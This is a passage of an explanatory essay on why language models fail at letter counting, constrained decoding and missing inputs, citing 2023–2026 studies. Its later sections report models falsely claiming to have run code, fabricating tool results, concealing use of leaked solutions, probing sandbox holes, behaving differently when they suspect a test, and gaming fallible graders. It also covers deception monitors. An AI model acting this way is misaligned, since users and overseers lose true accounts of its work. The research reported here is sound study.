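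The second is the missing character, which Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, calls a vocabulary gap. A model can sometimes write a character that has no token in its vocabulary. Pramod found that the vocabulary of TinyLlama, a small open model, contained none of the characters in the Odia script, yet its tokenizer could represent all of them as bytes. A model with such a tokenizer could also write an emoji that has no token of its own, but only if the emoji has a code in Unicode, the international standard for characters. The seahorse emoji has no code, so no redesign of the model could add it.

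Unicode doesn't seem likely to add a seahorse emoji soon. The Unicode Consortium approved its latest emojis on September 16, 2026 (Broni, 2026, *What's New In Unicode 18.0*). *Meet the next batch of emoji that you'll be using next year* (McNeal, 2026) lists nine new designs in that release, including a pickle and a lighthouse but no seahorse. The five candidates for 2027 don't include one either, although that list is still a draft (Hesse, 2026, *Unicode 19.0*).

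A model may also deny that an emoji exists when it does. If its training data ends before 2026, it may say there is no pickle emoji, which used to be true. The emoji now has a code, and the model could write it as bytes if it knew that code, so adding the code to the prompt would fix this.

### Repairs for letters, counts and missing characters

The simplest fix for letter-counting errors is to have the model spell out the word before it answers. Each letter then appears in the context as a separate token, and the model can keep a running count. This also helps when a count gets lost inside the model. Garcia suggests that written steps improve counting because they do in the text what the model fails to do internally. Reasoning models can spell out the word without being told to. The method still depends on the model spelling the word correctly, and Uzan and Pinter say only that spelling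 and code help "to some extent".

Another option is to vary the tokenization during training. BPE-dropout does this by randomly skipping some of the tokenizer's merges, so "cat" appears sometimes as one token and sometimes as two or three. The model could learn from this that the versions are equivalent and which letters they contain. Ayoobi and colleagues recommend training models to treat such versions alike and using a vocabulary that no longer has separate tokens for words with and without a leading space, but they haven't tested either idea. The benefit may be small, since ordinary fine-tuned models already handle unusual splits fairly well.

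A more radical architectural fix is to use byte-level models, which read and write single bytes and so have access to every letter of an English word. Each text also has only one possible encoding. This rules out phantom edits as Ayoobi and colleagues define them, though a model could still fail to replace a word.

The disadvantage is longer input, because "unbelievable" becomes 12 units instead of one. TinyLlama's tokenizer, for example, reads some Indian scripts almost entirely as bytes. Pramod found that it used an average of 1.34 tokens per word in Latin script and 22.6 per word in Kannada, so its context window holds about 1,528 words of English but only 91 of Kannada. Models designed for bytes can reduce this problem by grouping them internally, but a developer can't convert an existing model without substantial retraining.

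Byte-level models would probably still miscount letters. Llama 3.1 8B got 26.5% of the letter-counting questions wrong when it received each letter separately, and the models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested miscounted lists whose items were all visible. A byte-level model still has to count the letters and put the total in its answer. Byte-level input should help more with tasks that depend on a letter's position, which long tokens seem to hurt most.

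For an exact count of a word's letters, it is usually better to let the model run a short program. The model doesn't need to know how the word is spelled, because it can copy the tokens it received into the program, and the tokenizer turns them back into letters before the program runs. For the seahorse emoji, the model should instead search Unicode's official list to check whether the emoji exists before trying to print it.

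## Failures at the decoding step, and constrained decoding as a remedy

A model can give the right answer the highest score and still write a wrong one, because the decoding procedure may pick a different token. The pick is final, so a wrong word early in a reply stays in the context and influences everything the model writes after it. Developers can change how decoding works without retraining the model, and many restrict it so that the output always fits a required format. This restriction can itself cause honesty failures if the format leaves out the honest answer.

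### Asking the same question ten times

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time. If a user asks it in ten separate conversations and the draws are independent, the chance that all ten answers are right is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

So about two times in three, at least one of the ten answers will be wrong, even though the model's scores clearly favor the right answer each time.

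Lowering the temperature makes this rarer. If only two answers are possible and each is a single token, the odds of a right answer at a temperature of 1 are 9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, making them 81 to 1, which raises the chance of a right answer to 98.8% and the chance of ten in a row to 88%. At a temperature of zero, the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so all ten answers should be right.

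The drawback of greedy decoding is that it can also make a model consistently wrong. If the model assigns 40% probability to the right answer and 60% to a wrong one, greedy decoding produces the wrong one every time. With sampling, a user who asks again will probably notice that the answers vary, and software can use agreement between samples as a confidence score.

Greedy decoding may not give the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model starts its reply with "In" 40% of the time and then always gives the year 1912. It starts with "It" or "The" 30% of the time each, and then always gives 1913. The model has a 60% chance of answering 1913, but a greedy decoder picks "In", the most likely first word, and answers 1912. A temperature of zero also doesn't always make replies identical. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) ran small models at that setting with five different random seeds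 on the server, and their accuracy varied with the seed.

### Humanity's First Exam

A model's average accuracy is a poor measure of its consistency. Two models might both average 90% on 100 questions, one by always getting the same 90 right and the other by having a 90% chance of getting each question right on every attempt. Over ten rounds, the first would get 90 questions right every time, while the second would get only about 35 of the questions right in all ten rounds.

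Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of consistency on November 24, 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but they solved an average of only 85.8% of families (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants. According to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by its GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Weaker models did far worse, and one solved fewer than a fifth of the families consistently.

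Sampling explains only part of this. Each variant is a different context, so a model may get one of them wrong every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text, which suggests that many errors came from misreading the image rather than from sampling. The researchers also kept a prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Rojas concludes that even the best model gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong, but that rate is for families of questions chosen because models get them wrong.

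Ordinary users see inconsistency for other reasons too. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyzes the answers to 22 of those questions and reports that many were accurate, with clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases. A chatbot's answer can change overnight because of new search results or a model update, so these inconsistencies can't be attributed to decoding alone.

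### Defending an early mistake

When researchers asked GPT-4 in 2023 whether 9,677 is prime, it answered no and gave the factorization 13 × 745. (The product is 9,685, and 9,677 is prime.) When they asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, it correctly answered no.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) use "snowballing" to describe a model making an early mistake and then writing further false statements to stay consistent with it. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators, and routes through a list of flights. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got 39.9% right and GPT-4 only 16.6%, and both always justified their wrong answers. When given the false claims from their own justifications in a new conversation, ChatGPT recognized 67% of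 them as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%.

Their explanation is that such questions take several steps of work, while a model that starts with "No" has to decide in one. After that, "No" is part of the context, and the most natural continuation is a reason for it. (Smaller open models also mostly settle whether to answer or abstain before the first token, as the previous evidence on unanswerable questions showed.)

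Within each set, the right answer was always the same, so scores far below 50% may partly reflect a bias toward one answer. On prime numbers, this bias could also inflate the recognition rate, since a model that answers no to most questions about large numbers will deny both that 9,677 is prime and that 13 divides it. The bias can't explain the recognition rates on the other two sets, where the models first wrongly answered yes and then rejected their own supporting claims.

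The models made about as many mistakes at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 as with greedy decoding. Limiting the draw to the few most likely tokens wouldn't help either, because it makes the model more likely to commit to an answer immediately. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question did help, because it led the models to work through the problem before answering. Errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time.

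### Models that revise themselves

Zhang and colleagues suggested training models to reason before they answer and to take back mistakes. Today's reasoning models do both. They still can't delete a token, but they can write that the last step was wrong and continue from there, and the user usually sees only the final answer.

How well this works is less clear. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* reports a 2025 experiment in which researchers planted errors in models' reasoning. Every model corrected some of the errors, including models not specially trained to do so, but only DeepSeek's R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, also from 2025, reports that when a reasoning model's first step is wrong, its final answer is likely to be wrong too. This could be because hard questions cause errors at both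 points. Planting errors avoids this problem, but models may more easily spot mistakes they would never have made themselves.

Snowballing also occurs in long factual answers, which may require no reasoning. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked each claim in such answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the ratio was 1.71.

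Bigger models made fewer false claims overall in Chakrabarti's data, although Chakrabarti concludes that they are less reliable. After a true claim, the next claim was false 74% of the time for the smallest model and 29% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after a false claim, so the bigger model did better in both cases. Errors multiply faster in bigger models, but from a much lower starting rate. On one benchmark, the largest Qwen3 model's rate of false claims rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%.

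Models may also mention well-known facts first and obscure ones later, which would make late errors more common without any snowballing. To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti changed only the decoding. At each step, the software compared the model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model. Where the two disagreed sharply, it made the model less likely to pick tokens with an unusual amount of disagreement, while keeping the average disagreement the same. At the best setting for each of six models, this removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. However, some of the stronger model's knowledge may have leaked into the answers through this comparison, and a developer who can run the stronger model at every step could use it to answer the question instead.

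Letting models reason before they answer has probably solved most of the problem seen in 2023, when models had to give an answer before working it out. There doesn't seem to be a comparable test of the leading reasoning models of 2026 on long factual answers, where rereading an invented birthday gives a model little new reason to doubt it.

### How constrained decoding works

Sometimes the software forces an early commitment. A program that reads a model's output may need a single word from a list, or JSON, a standard format made up of labeled fields. Constrained decoding ensures this by adding some steps before each token:

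1. The software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the format.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to one again.
4. The decoder picks a token, and the cycle repeats.

If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, an allowed token ends up with the probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \sum_{j \text{ allowed}} p_j.$$

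Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call $\alpha$ the feasible mass in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. They measure the distortion at each step as $\log(1/\alpha)$. This is zero if the model would have written only allowed tokens without the constraint, and it grows as $\alpha$ shrinks.

Suppose an insurer's software uses a model to determine whether a contract covers flood damage, and the contract is unclear on this point. The model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.7, "yes" 0.2 and "no" 0.1. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the probability of "yes" rises to 0.2/0.3, or 67%.

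| Answer | Model's own probability | Format with "yes" and "no" | Format with "unknown" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Yes | 20% | 67% | 20% |
| No | 10% | 33% | 10% |

A greedy decoder will answer "yes" every time, and any program that treats the rescaled probability as confidence will record 67% for an answer to which the model gave 20%. Further training can't fix this while the format allows only "yes" and "no", because it can only move probability between those two answers. Adding "unknown" to the format fixes it immediately, because greedy decoding then chooses "unknown" every time.

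If the developer can't change the format, the software could still record $\alpha$ and send cases with a low $\alpha$ to a person. This signal is noisy, because a low $\alpha$ can mean that the model was uncertain or just that it would have started with "The answer is" where the format required a bracket.

### When "unknown" is allowed but rarely chosen

A model may express doubt in words that the format doesn't allow. Suppose the 0.7 in the flood example consists of 0.1 for "unknown", 0.3 for "unclear" and 0.3 for "can't tell". A format that allows only "yes", "no" and "unknown" keeps 0.4 of the total probability. After rescaling, "yes" has 0.5 and "unknown" has 0.25, so a greedy decoder again answers "yes".

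Lee's experiments suggest that something like this happens in practice. Three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters had to choose one of ten tools for a user's request, or answer "None" if none was suitable. Both the prompt and the constrained format always included "None" as an option. In English, the smallest model correctly declined 65.0% of the time when it wrote freely but only 35.5% of the time under the constraint. Across the three models and two languages, the constraint clearly reduced correct refusals in four of six cases and made no clear difference in the other two.

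The same constraint improved the choice of tool in all six cases when a suitable tool existed. For the smallest model in English, accuracy rose from 26.0% to 43.0%. The constraint therefore pushed the models toward naming a tool, which hurts when none is needed. An exploratory analysis also fits the explanation about wording. The probability on forbidden first tokens made no difference to lost refusals below about 48%, but above that the losses rose steeply.

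Some of the harm from imposing a format can come from the length limit that often accompanies it. In Korean, stopping the smallest model after one line lowered its rate of correct refusals by 20.0 percentage points, and adding the list of allowed answers raised it by 19.5. A developer who measured only the combined effect would see a change of −0.5 points and conclude that neither step mattered. Across models and languages, most of the refusals that the list repaired had been outputs with no readable answer.

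These models are very small, and larger ones may do better. Still, after adding "unknown" to a format, a developer should check how often the model uses it on questions that have no answer. If the model tends to use other wording, the format could accept several phrases and the software could treat them all as "unknown".

### Valid output and true output

Constrained decoding is very good at producing valid formats. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that it raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% in six open models. Some of the invalid outputs that remained may have reached a length limit before the format was complete. Accuracy did not improve; it was 57.3% without the constraint and 55.7% with it.

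A valid output can still contain no answer. When the same researchers forced OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano to answer competition mathematics questions in XML, another format with labeled fields, its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The model did well with XML when the format wasn't enforced, and with JSON when it was, so its training had probably covered only JSON.

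Forms that a model fills in to check work have the same weakness. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, a model reviewing failed reasoning had to find and classify the first fatal error. According to Lee, the model filled in the required form almost perfectly but missed the deeper errors.

If a system retrieves five documents and allows the model to cite only those, no citation can point to a document that doesn't exist. But the constraint doesn't ensure that the cited document supports the claim. Suppose the model gives a probability of 80% to an invented title, 10% to document 3 and 10% to the other four documents together. Removing the invented title raises the probability of document 3 to 50%. If document 3 doesn't support the claim, citing it is a harder error to catch than citing the invented title, because a reader has to read the document instead of doing a quick search.

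Letting the model write "no source" would help, as "unknown" does in the flood example. A stricter rule could allow only word-for-word quotations from the documents, which would rule out invented quotes but not misleading ones. A person or another program would still have to compare the claim with the source.

### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

In 2024, Tam and others reported that models become less accurate when they have to answer in a fixed format. Researchers have since disagreed about the cause.

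Reddy and colleagues blame the rescaling, because each time the format forces a token that the model considered unlikely, the text moves further from what the model would normally write. In one of their examples, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a field with the final answer. Under the constraint it answers 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it first writes a draft without the constraint and then fills in the field with the draft in its context, it correctly answers 14. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting first raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 32.9% to 43.5%.

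Lee and colleagues found that most of the harm comes from asking for a format, before anything enforces it. They compared free answers with answers to a prompt that asked for a format, with and without enforcement. The request alone lowered the scores of six open models by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered them by only another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a clear effect, 36 already showed it without enforcement.

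The drafting result doesn't prove that rescaling causes the harm. A format with only an answer field makes the model answer before it has worked through the problem, as in the prime number test, so a draft would help even if rescaling did no harm. The formats in *The Format Tax* include a field for reasoning before the answer, which may be why enforcing them did so little harm. This also suggests that a format should never put the answer before the explanation.

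Both groups recommend letting the model reason freely and formatting the result afterward. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, answering freely and then reformatting clearly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with the one-step method and clearly reduced it in 2. Hidden reasoning before a formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. However, adding the second step takes more time and about twice as many tokens.

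Not every model has this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing on average when they had to use JSON, even when the format was enforced. A developer using a current commercial model and a common format has more reason to worry about which answers the format permits than about its effect on reasoning. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to constraints that affect what counts as a correct answer, such as a list of tools.

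### Correcting the distortion

A format can distort the model's choice between answers even if it includes every answer the developer wants, because the software checks only the next token. Suppose a format allows "yes, confirmed" and "not confirmed". The model starts with "yes" 60% of the time, but it would then nearly always continue with "probably", and "confirmed" has a probability of only 10%. It starts with "not" 40% of the time, and "confirmed" then has a probability of 90%.

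The software allows both first words, "yes" and "not", so their probabilities stay at 60% and 40%. After "yes", it blocks "probably" and forces "confirmed", so the result is "yes, confirmed" 60% of the time. Without the constraint, the model would write "yes, confirmed" only 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1) and "not confirmed" 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9). If the model wrote freely and the software kept only the valid replies, "yes, confirmed" would make up 6/42 of them, or 14%.

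*Attention Meets Reachability*, a 2026 paper, proves that the two procedures give the same probabilities at a given step only if every allowed token is equally likely to lead to a valid ending. Here the chances are 10% after "yes" and 90% after "not", so the probabilities differ.

Discarding invalid replies corrects the distortion exactly, but it takes many attempts when few replies are valid. A more efficient method uses the $\alpha$ values the software has already computed. Reddy and colleagues show that constrained decoding produces a valid reply with its original probability divided by the product of the $\alpha$ values along the way, so weighting each reply by that product undoes the distortion. In the example, the weighted probabilities are 0.6 × 0.1 for "yes, confirmed" and 0.4 × 0.9 for "not confirmed", the same 6 to 36 ratio as before. Methods based on sequential Monte Carlo apply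 this weighting while the model is still writing. They keep many unfinished replies, copy those with high weights and drop those with low ones.

If enforcing ordinary formatting lowers scores by only 1.6 points, these methods can't improve them much on average. They should matter more where a format often rules out the model's most likely continuation, such as "probably".

They do not help with the flood question. "Yes" and "no" are complete answers of one token each, so both are certain to end validly, and by the theorem there is no distortion to correct. A perfect method would still answer "yes" 67% of the time, because that is the right probability once "unknown" is ruled out.

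## Failures caused by what the interface hides from the model

Adding an "unknown" option to a format helps only if the model can detect when to use it. Often the screen shows the user a file icon or a model's name, but nothing in the model's context corresponds to it. The model then has to work out by itself that something is missing, which it sometimes can't do.

### Files that never arrive

Suppose a tenant uploads a scanned lease to a chatbot and asks how much notice the landlord has to give. The software extracts the text from the file and puts it into the context above the question. But the scan is only an image, so the extraction returns nothing. Unless the software checks for an empty result, the model receives only the question, even though the tenant sees the file's icon next to it.

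The model might reply that the landlord has to give 60 days' notice because many leases say so. This would be an honesty failure, since the model can see that the question is about "this lease" and that there is no lease in the context. But it can't tell whether the tenant forgot to attach the lease or the software lost it, because the context is the same either way. The best the model can do is ask for the lease, and if the tenant uploads the same scan again, the lease will be missing again.

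A file that arrives in part is harder to deal with. Say the lease has 60 pages and the software keeps only the first 40 to save space. If it doesn't mark the cut, the context may be the same as for a 40-page lease. Even a model that reads every word will then report that the lease has no clause on early termination, although there is one on page 52. By the argument from identical contexts, no training can teach the model to tell the two leases apart unless the text contains a clue, such as a sentence that breaks off or a page numbered "40 of 60". The model could learn to add "in the part I received" to all such answers, but it would then say this about complete files too, and readers would soon ignore it.

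### Tools that fail or don't exist

When a tool such as search fails, the software has to put something in the model's context in place of the result. An error code shows that the search didn't happen. Some programs instead return an empty list, just as they would for a search with no matches. A lawyer who asks for rulings on a point of law may then read that there are none, although the search never ran.

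A tool can also be missing altogether, as when a user asks a model to run a program but the developer hasn't connected a tool for running code. The model may still write a request in the format it learned in training. Unless the software recognizes the request and stops the model, the most natural thing for the model to write next is a result. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier Claude models often wrote both the request and the result, as if a command line or database had responded.

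Constrained decoding can prevent this failure by forbidding the tokens that open a tool result, since only the software should write those. But the model could still falsely write "I ran the tests and they passed" as an ordinary sentence.

### Reasoning deleted between turns

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in 2025 by the research lab Transluce, reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned such claims, it often made up more details to defend them. Transluce also found that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT models did. OpenAI has since acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, falsely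 said it had completed tasks, and made up past experiences.

One of Transluce's hypotheses is that the model falsely claimed to have run programs because the interface deleted its private reasoning before the next turn. When a user asked how the model had arrived at a number, the context contained the number but not the reasoning behind it. The model still had to give an explanation, and "I ran a program" was a plausible one.

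In the guessing game described earlier, suppose a model writes "my number is 7" in its private reasoning and replies "DONE", and the software then deletes the reasoning. The context is now the same as if the model had chosen 4. If the model chooses 7 in 40% of games and every other number less often, the best it can do is always answer 7 and be right 40% of the time. If the software kept the reasoning, the model could be right every time.

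However, deletion can explain only what a model says about earlier turns. If a model falsely claims in its first reply that it ran code, all its reasoning is still in the context, so the claim must have another cause. The model may be imitating its training text, where people who post numbers have often run a program to get them. Claude's account of carrying the 1 may have a similar origin. The model may also have learned to make such claims through rewards. OpenAI notes that models can learn to trick fallible graders because attempts that look successful earn a high reward. A grader that sees only the final answer can't check whether any code ran, so claiming to have tested the answer may raise the score.

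Transluce's comparison of reasoning models with GPT models doesn't show whether losing access to earlier reasoning causes a model to make false claims. The reasoning models lost their private reasoning between turns, but they also went through more of the kind of training that could reward false claims.

Researchers could test directly whether deleting a model's reasoning causes it to give false accounts of how it reached an answer. They would ask the model to explain an answer it had just given, under three conditions. The software would keep the earlier reasoning in the context in the first, delete it in the second, and replace it with unrelated text of the same length in the third, as a control. If deletion is the cause, the model should give fewer false accounts when it can see its earlier reasoning, and unrelated text shouldn't help. Open models make this easy because the researcher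 controls the whole context. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment of this kind.

At least one similar case can't be due to deletion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an early version of the model in a chat with no tool for running code. The model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, proposed two strategies, and reported at the end of the same reply that the second had won decisively in its runs. When Anthropic's researchers used a tool to turn the model's internal activity at that point into words, the output included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

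If the readout is right, the model had the information and could have stated it, so training should be able to help. But this is a single example, from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning. It shows that a model can invent a test run with all its reasoning available, but not how often this happens.

### Which model is running

Users sometimes ask a chatbot which model they are talking to. Fine-tuning can store a model's name in its weights, but this doesn't help when the same weights have two names. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. If nothing in the context indicates which product is running, training can't make the model answer correctly in both products. Similarly, gpt-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses more computation on each answer. A line in the system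 prompt naming the product is enough to solve this.

The model can also change during a conversation. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT switched users to smaller versions once they reached a usage limit. In Fable 5.1, a safety filter can switch the conversation to another model. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 took over after the filter blocked something related to cybersecurity, and Claude Opus 5 took over after blocks related to biology or AI research.

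When a conversation switches to a new model, the previous model's replies remain in the context. If the software marks them like the new model's own, nothing indicates that another model wrote them. A user who asks "why did you choose this method?" may then get a first-person account of a decision that a different model made. With a note in the context at the point of the switch, the new model could answer that an earlier model made the decision. A notice on the screen would inform the user of the switch without their having to ask.

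### Training on impossible tasks

OpenAI responded to o3's false claims mainly by training gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do them. Some were coding tasks that were far too large or needed a network connection or hardware the model didn't have. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool such as web browsing or made it return error codes. In a third group, OpenAI removed something essential from the user's request, such as the image a question was about.

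Making the tasks impossible on purpose helps with grading, because the developer then knows which tasks are impossible and can reward admissions of failure on those alone. If admitting failure earns nothing, training encourages the model to make up reports, since some will get past the grader, just as ordinary benchmarks encourage guessing. Rewarding every admission would let the model earn points by giving up on tasks it could have done.

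OpenAI then measured how often each model's response misrepresented its reasoning or actions:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |

These are large improvements, but it isn't clear how much the impossible tasks contributed. The newer model differs from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI also worked on reducing its factual errors. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have to train two versions of the same model, one with the impossible tasks and one without, and it hasn't reported doing this.

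The tests also cover the same kinds of situations as the training, so they may overstate how well the honesty carries over to other gaps. On AbstentionBench, a broader test of unanswerable questions, the improvement was much smaller. In the coding test, gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive for 10 of 11 types of obstacles, which is some evidence that it learned more than a few set phrases.

Coding improved least, possibly because a missing image is obvious before the model starts, while a coding obstacle may appear only after a lot of work. By then the model may have finished part of the task, which makes it easier to describe the whole task as done.

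None of the three tests measures the opposite mistake, in which a model says it can't do something it could have done. A model that always claimed to have no image would get a perfect score on the chart test. A developer who uses this kind of training should also run the same questions with the images in place.

The improvement was smaller in ordinary use. OpenAI used a monitor to check the models' private reasoning in a large set of conversations meant to represent real traffic. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking, a reduction of 56%. These figures cover all kinds of deception, including minor ones, and most real conversations don't involve a missing file or a broken tool.

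The monitor also makes mistakes. On an internal set of conversations, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. If deception is rarer in real traffic than in that set, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms.

gpt-5-thinking was more deceptive than o3 in one category, where it decided not to cite sources although the system prompt required them. OpenAI adds that in many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite. Those cases look more like a fault in the prompt than in the model, because the prompt required sources that the model didn't have. Changing the instruction to "cite sources if you have any, and otherwise say that you have none" would give the model an honest way to comply.

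### Anthropic's tests for invented inputs

Anthropic calls this kind of failure "input hallucination" and tests for it in two ways. In some prompts, the model is asked to use a tool it doesn't have. Others refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder. The score is the share of replies in which the model doesn't make up what is missing.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that, when tools were missing, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 35.1%, Opus 4.6 scored 26.0% and Mythos Preview scored 84.8%. So Opus 4.6 invented something about three times in four, more often than the version before it. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) gives a score of 89.5% for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview typically said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

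Missing inputs seem to be easier for models to handle than missing tools. Mythos Preview failed 6.2% of the time with missing inputs, compared with 15% with missing tools. This may be because a missing attachment is obvious from the conversation. To notice a missing tool, the model has to check the request against its list of tools, and it can often write convincing output without the tool.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 measures input hallucination, which here means inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. The measurement is part of a broader automated audit of about 4,100 sessions, in which one model sets up simulated scenarios and another scores how the tested model behaves. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models and was also less likely to claim falsely that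 it had finished a task. Anthropic warns that the scores depend on the choice of scenarios, so they are useful mainly for comparing models and don't show how often users will encounter the problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 was released three weeks later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it has the best overall results so far on this audit, which now includes more impossible tasks.

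A model that suspects a test may be more careful than usual, and a question about a missing attachment can look a lot like a test. According to Anthropic figures collected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), readouts of internal activity linked a belief that the situation was a test to a concrete choice by the model in 35% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. cheema says Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this belief changes the model's behavior. The audit may therefore understate how often the models invent missing inputs for real users.

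During training runs, the software records what the model did. Anthropic compared models' final reports with these records, using a classifier designed to flag only clear contradictions. On shared tasks, it flagged 0.59% of attempts by Opus 4.6 and 0.18% by Mythos 5.1. The true rates are probably higher, since the classifier ignores doubtful cases. Still, the decline agrees with the audit, and this comparison doesn't depend on another model's impression of how honest a reply sounds.

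### Telling the model or teaching it to notice

Suppose 1,000 users each upload a file, and 20 of the uploads fail without any warning. If the chatbot makes up answers as often as o3 did about missing images, about 17 of those 20 users get a false answer. At gpt-5-thinking's rate, about two do. Either way, all 20 still lack the answer they wanted, and even those who get an honest reply don't learn what went wrong. If the software checks each file and displays "We couldn't find any text in this scan", the user can fix the problem before asking a question.

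The software has to check that the file reached the model. "Upload successful" may mean only that the file is in storage, and the message could make things worse by leading both the user and the model to treat the file as available. A useful receipt describes what reached the model, such as "lease.pdf: pages 1–40 of 60 included". It should appear in the model's context as well as on the screen, so that the answer can include a note that it covers only those pages. For a search, the software should distinguish "search failed" from "search completed, no results".

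The model also needs some record of reasoning that would otherwise be deleted. The software could keep all of the reasoning in the context, but this takes up space. Adding a line after each reply that lists the tools that ran would take up less. If a user later asks whether the model really tested the code, the model can tell from "tools run: none" that it didn't. The line wouldn't help the model explain how it chose a number, and even with all its reasoning available, the model might leave out what influenced it, as the tests with hints showed.

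These messages help only if the model uses them. OpenAI included failing tools in its training because earlier models had invented information when a tool was unreliable. Some of the simulated failures returned error codes, so the training had to teach the model to act on an error message as well as to notice when a tool failed without one. Similarly, the small model given the current year in its prompt often failed to repeat the year until researchers fine-tuned the model on similar examples. It makes sense to train a model on the same receipts and error messages that it will receive in the finished product.

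An error message should also make clear whether the obstacle is a fault or a deliberate restriction. Anthropic has found that models sometimes respond to an impossible task by looking for holes in their sandbox, the closed-off environment they run in. An error that reads only "connection failed" could encourage a model to look for another way out. A message such as "Network access is off for this task. If you need it, stop and tell the user" gives the model an honest alternative, though it can't replace a secure sandbox.

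The main advantage of training is that it works even in software that nobody has fixed. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't control the thousands of applications that use its models, and many application developers will never add a receipt. A model that has learned to say "I don't see a file" will say it in every application. But when a file arrives with pages missing, or a failed search looks like one that found no results, the model can't detect the problem, so the application's developer has to fix the software.

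Showing records to the user also helps when the interface hides nothing from the model. Anthropic gave models coding tasks with the solution left somewhere in the files. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without saying so 70.1% of the time, although it could have told the user where the solution came from. If the application showed each reply with a list of the files the model had opened, the user could find out anyway.

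## How far fine-tuning alone can go

Developers fine-tune models for honesty by training them to say when a file is missing, to say "I don't know" when they don't know a fact, to state how confident they are, and to admit mistakes when asked. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such training often reduced false answers or exposed them. It is less clear how much useful behavior models lose in the process, and whether they stay honest on questions unlike those in their training.

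### Examples that teach "I don't know"

To teach a model to say "I don't know", a developer first has to find out what the model doesn't know. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a model each training question 256 times. If none of the answers was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model on the edited data.

This way of finding out what a model knows is lenient. Suppose a model has no idea when someone was born and guesses each of 365 dates equally often. The chance that at least one of 256 guesses is right is

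$$1 - \left(\tfrac{364}{365}\right)^{256} \approx 0.50.$$

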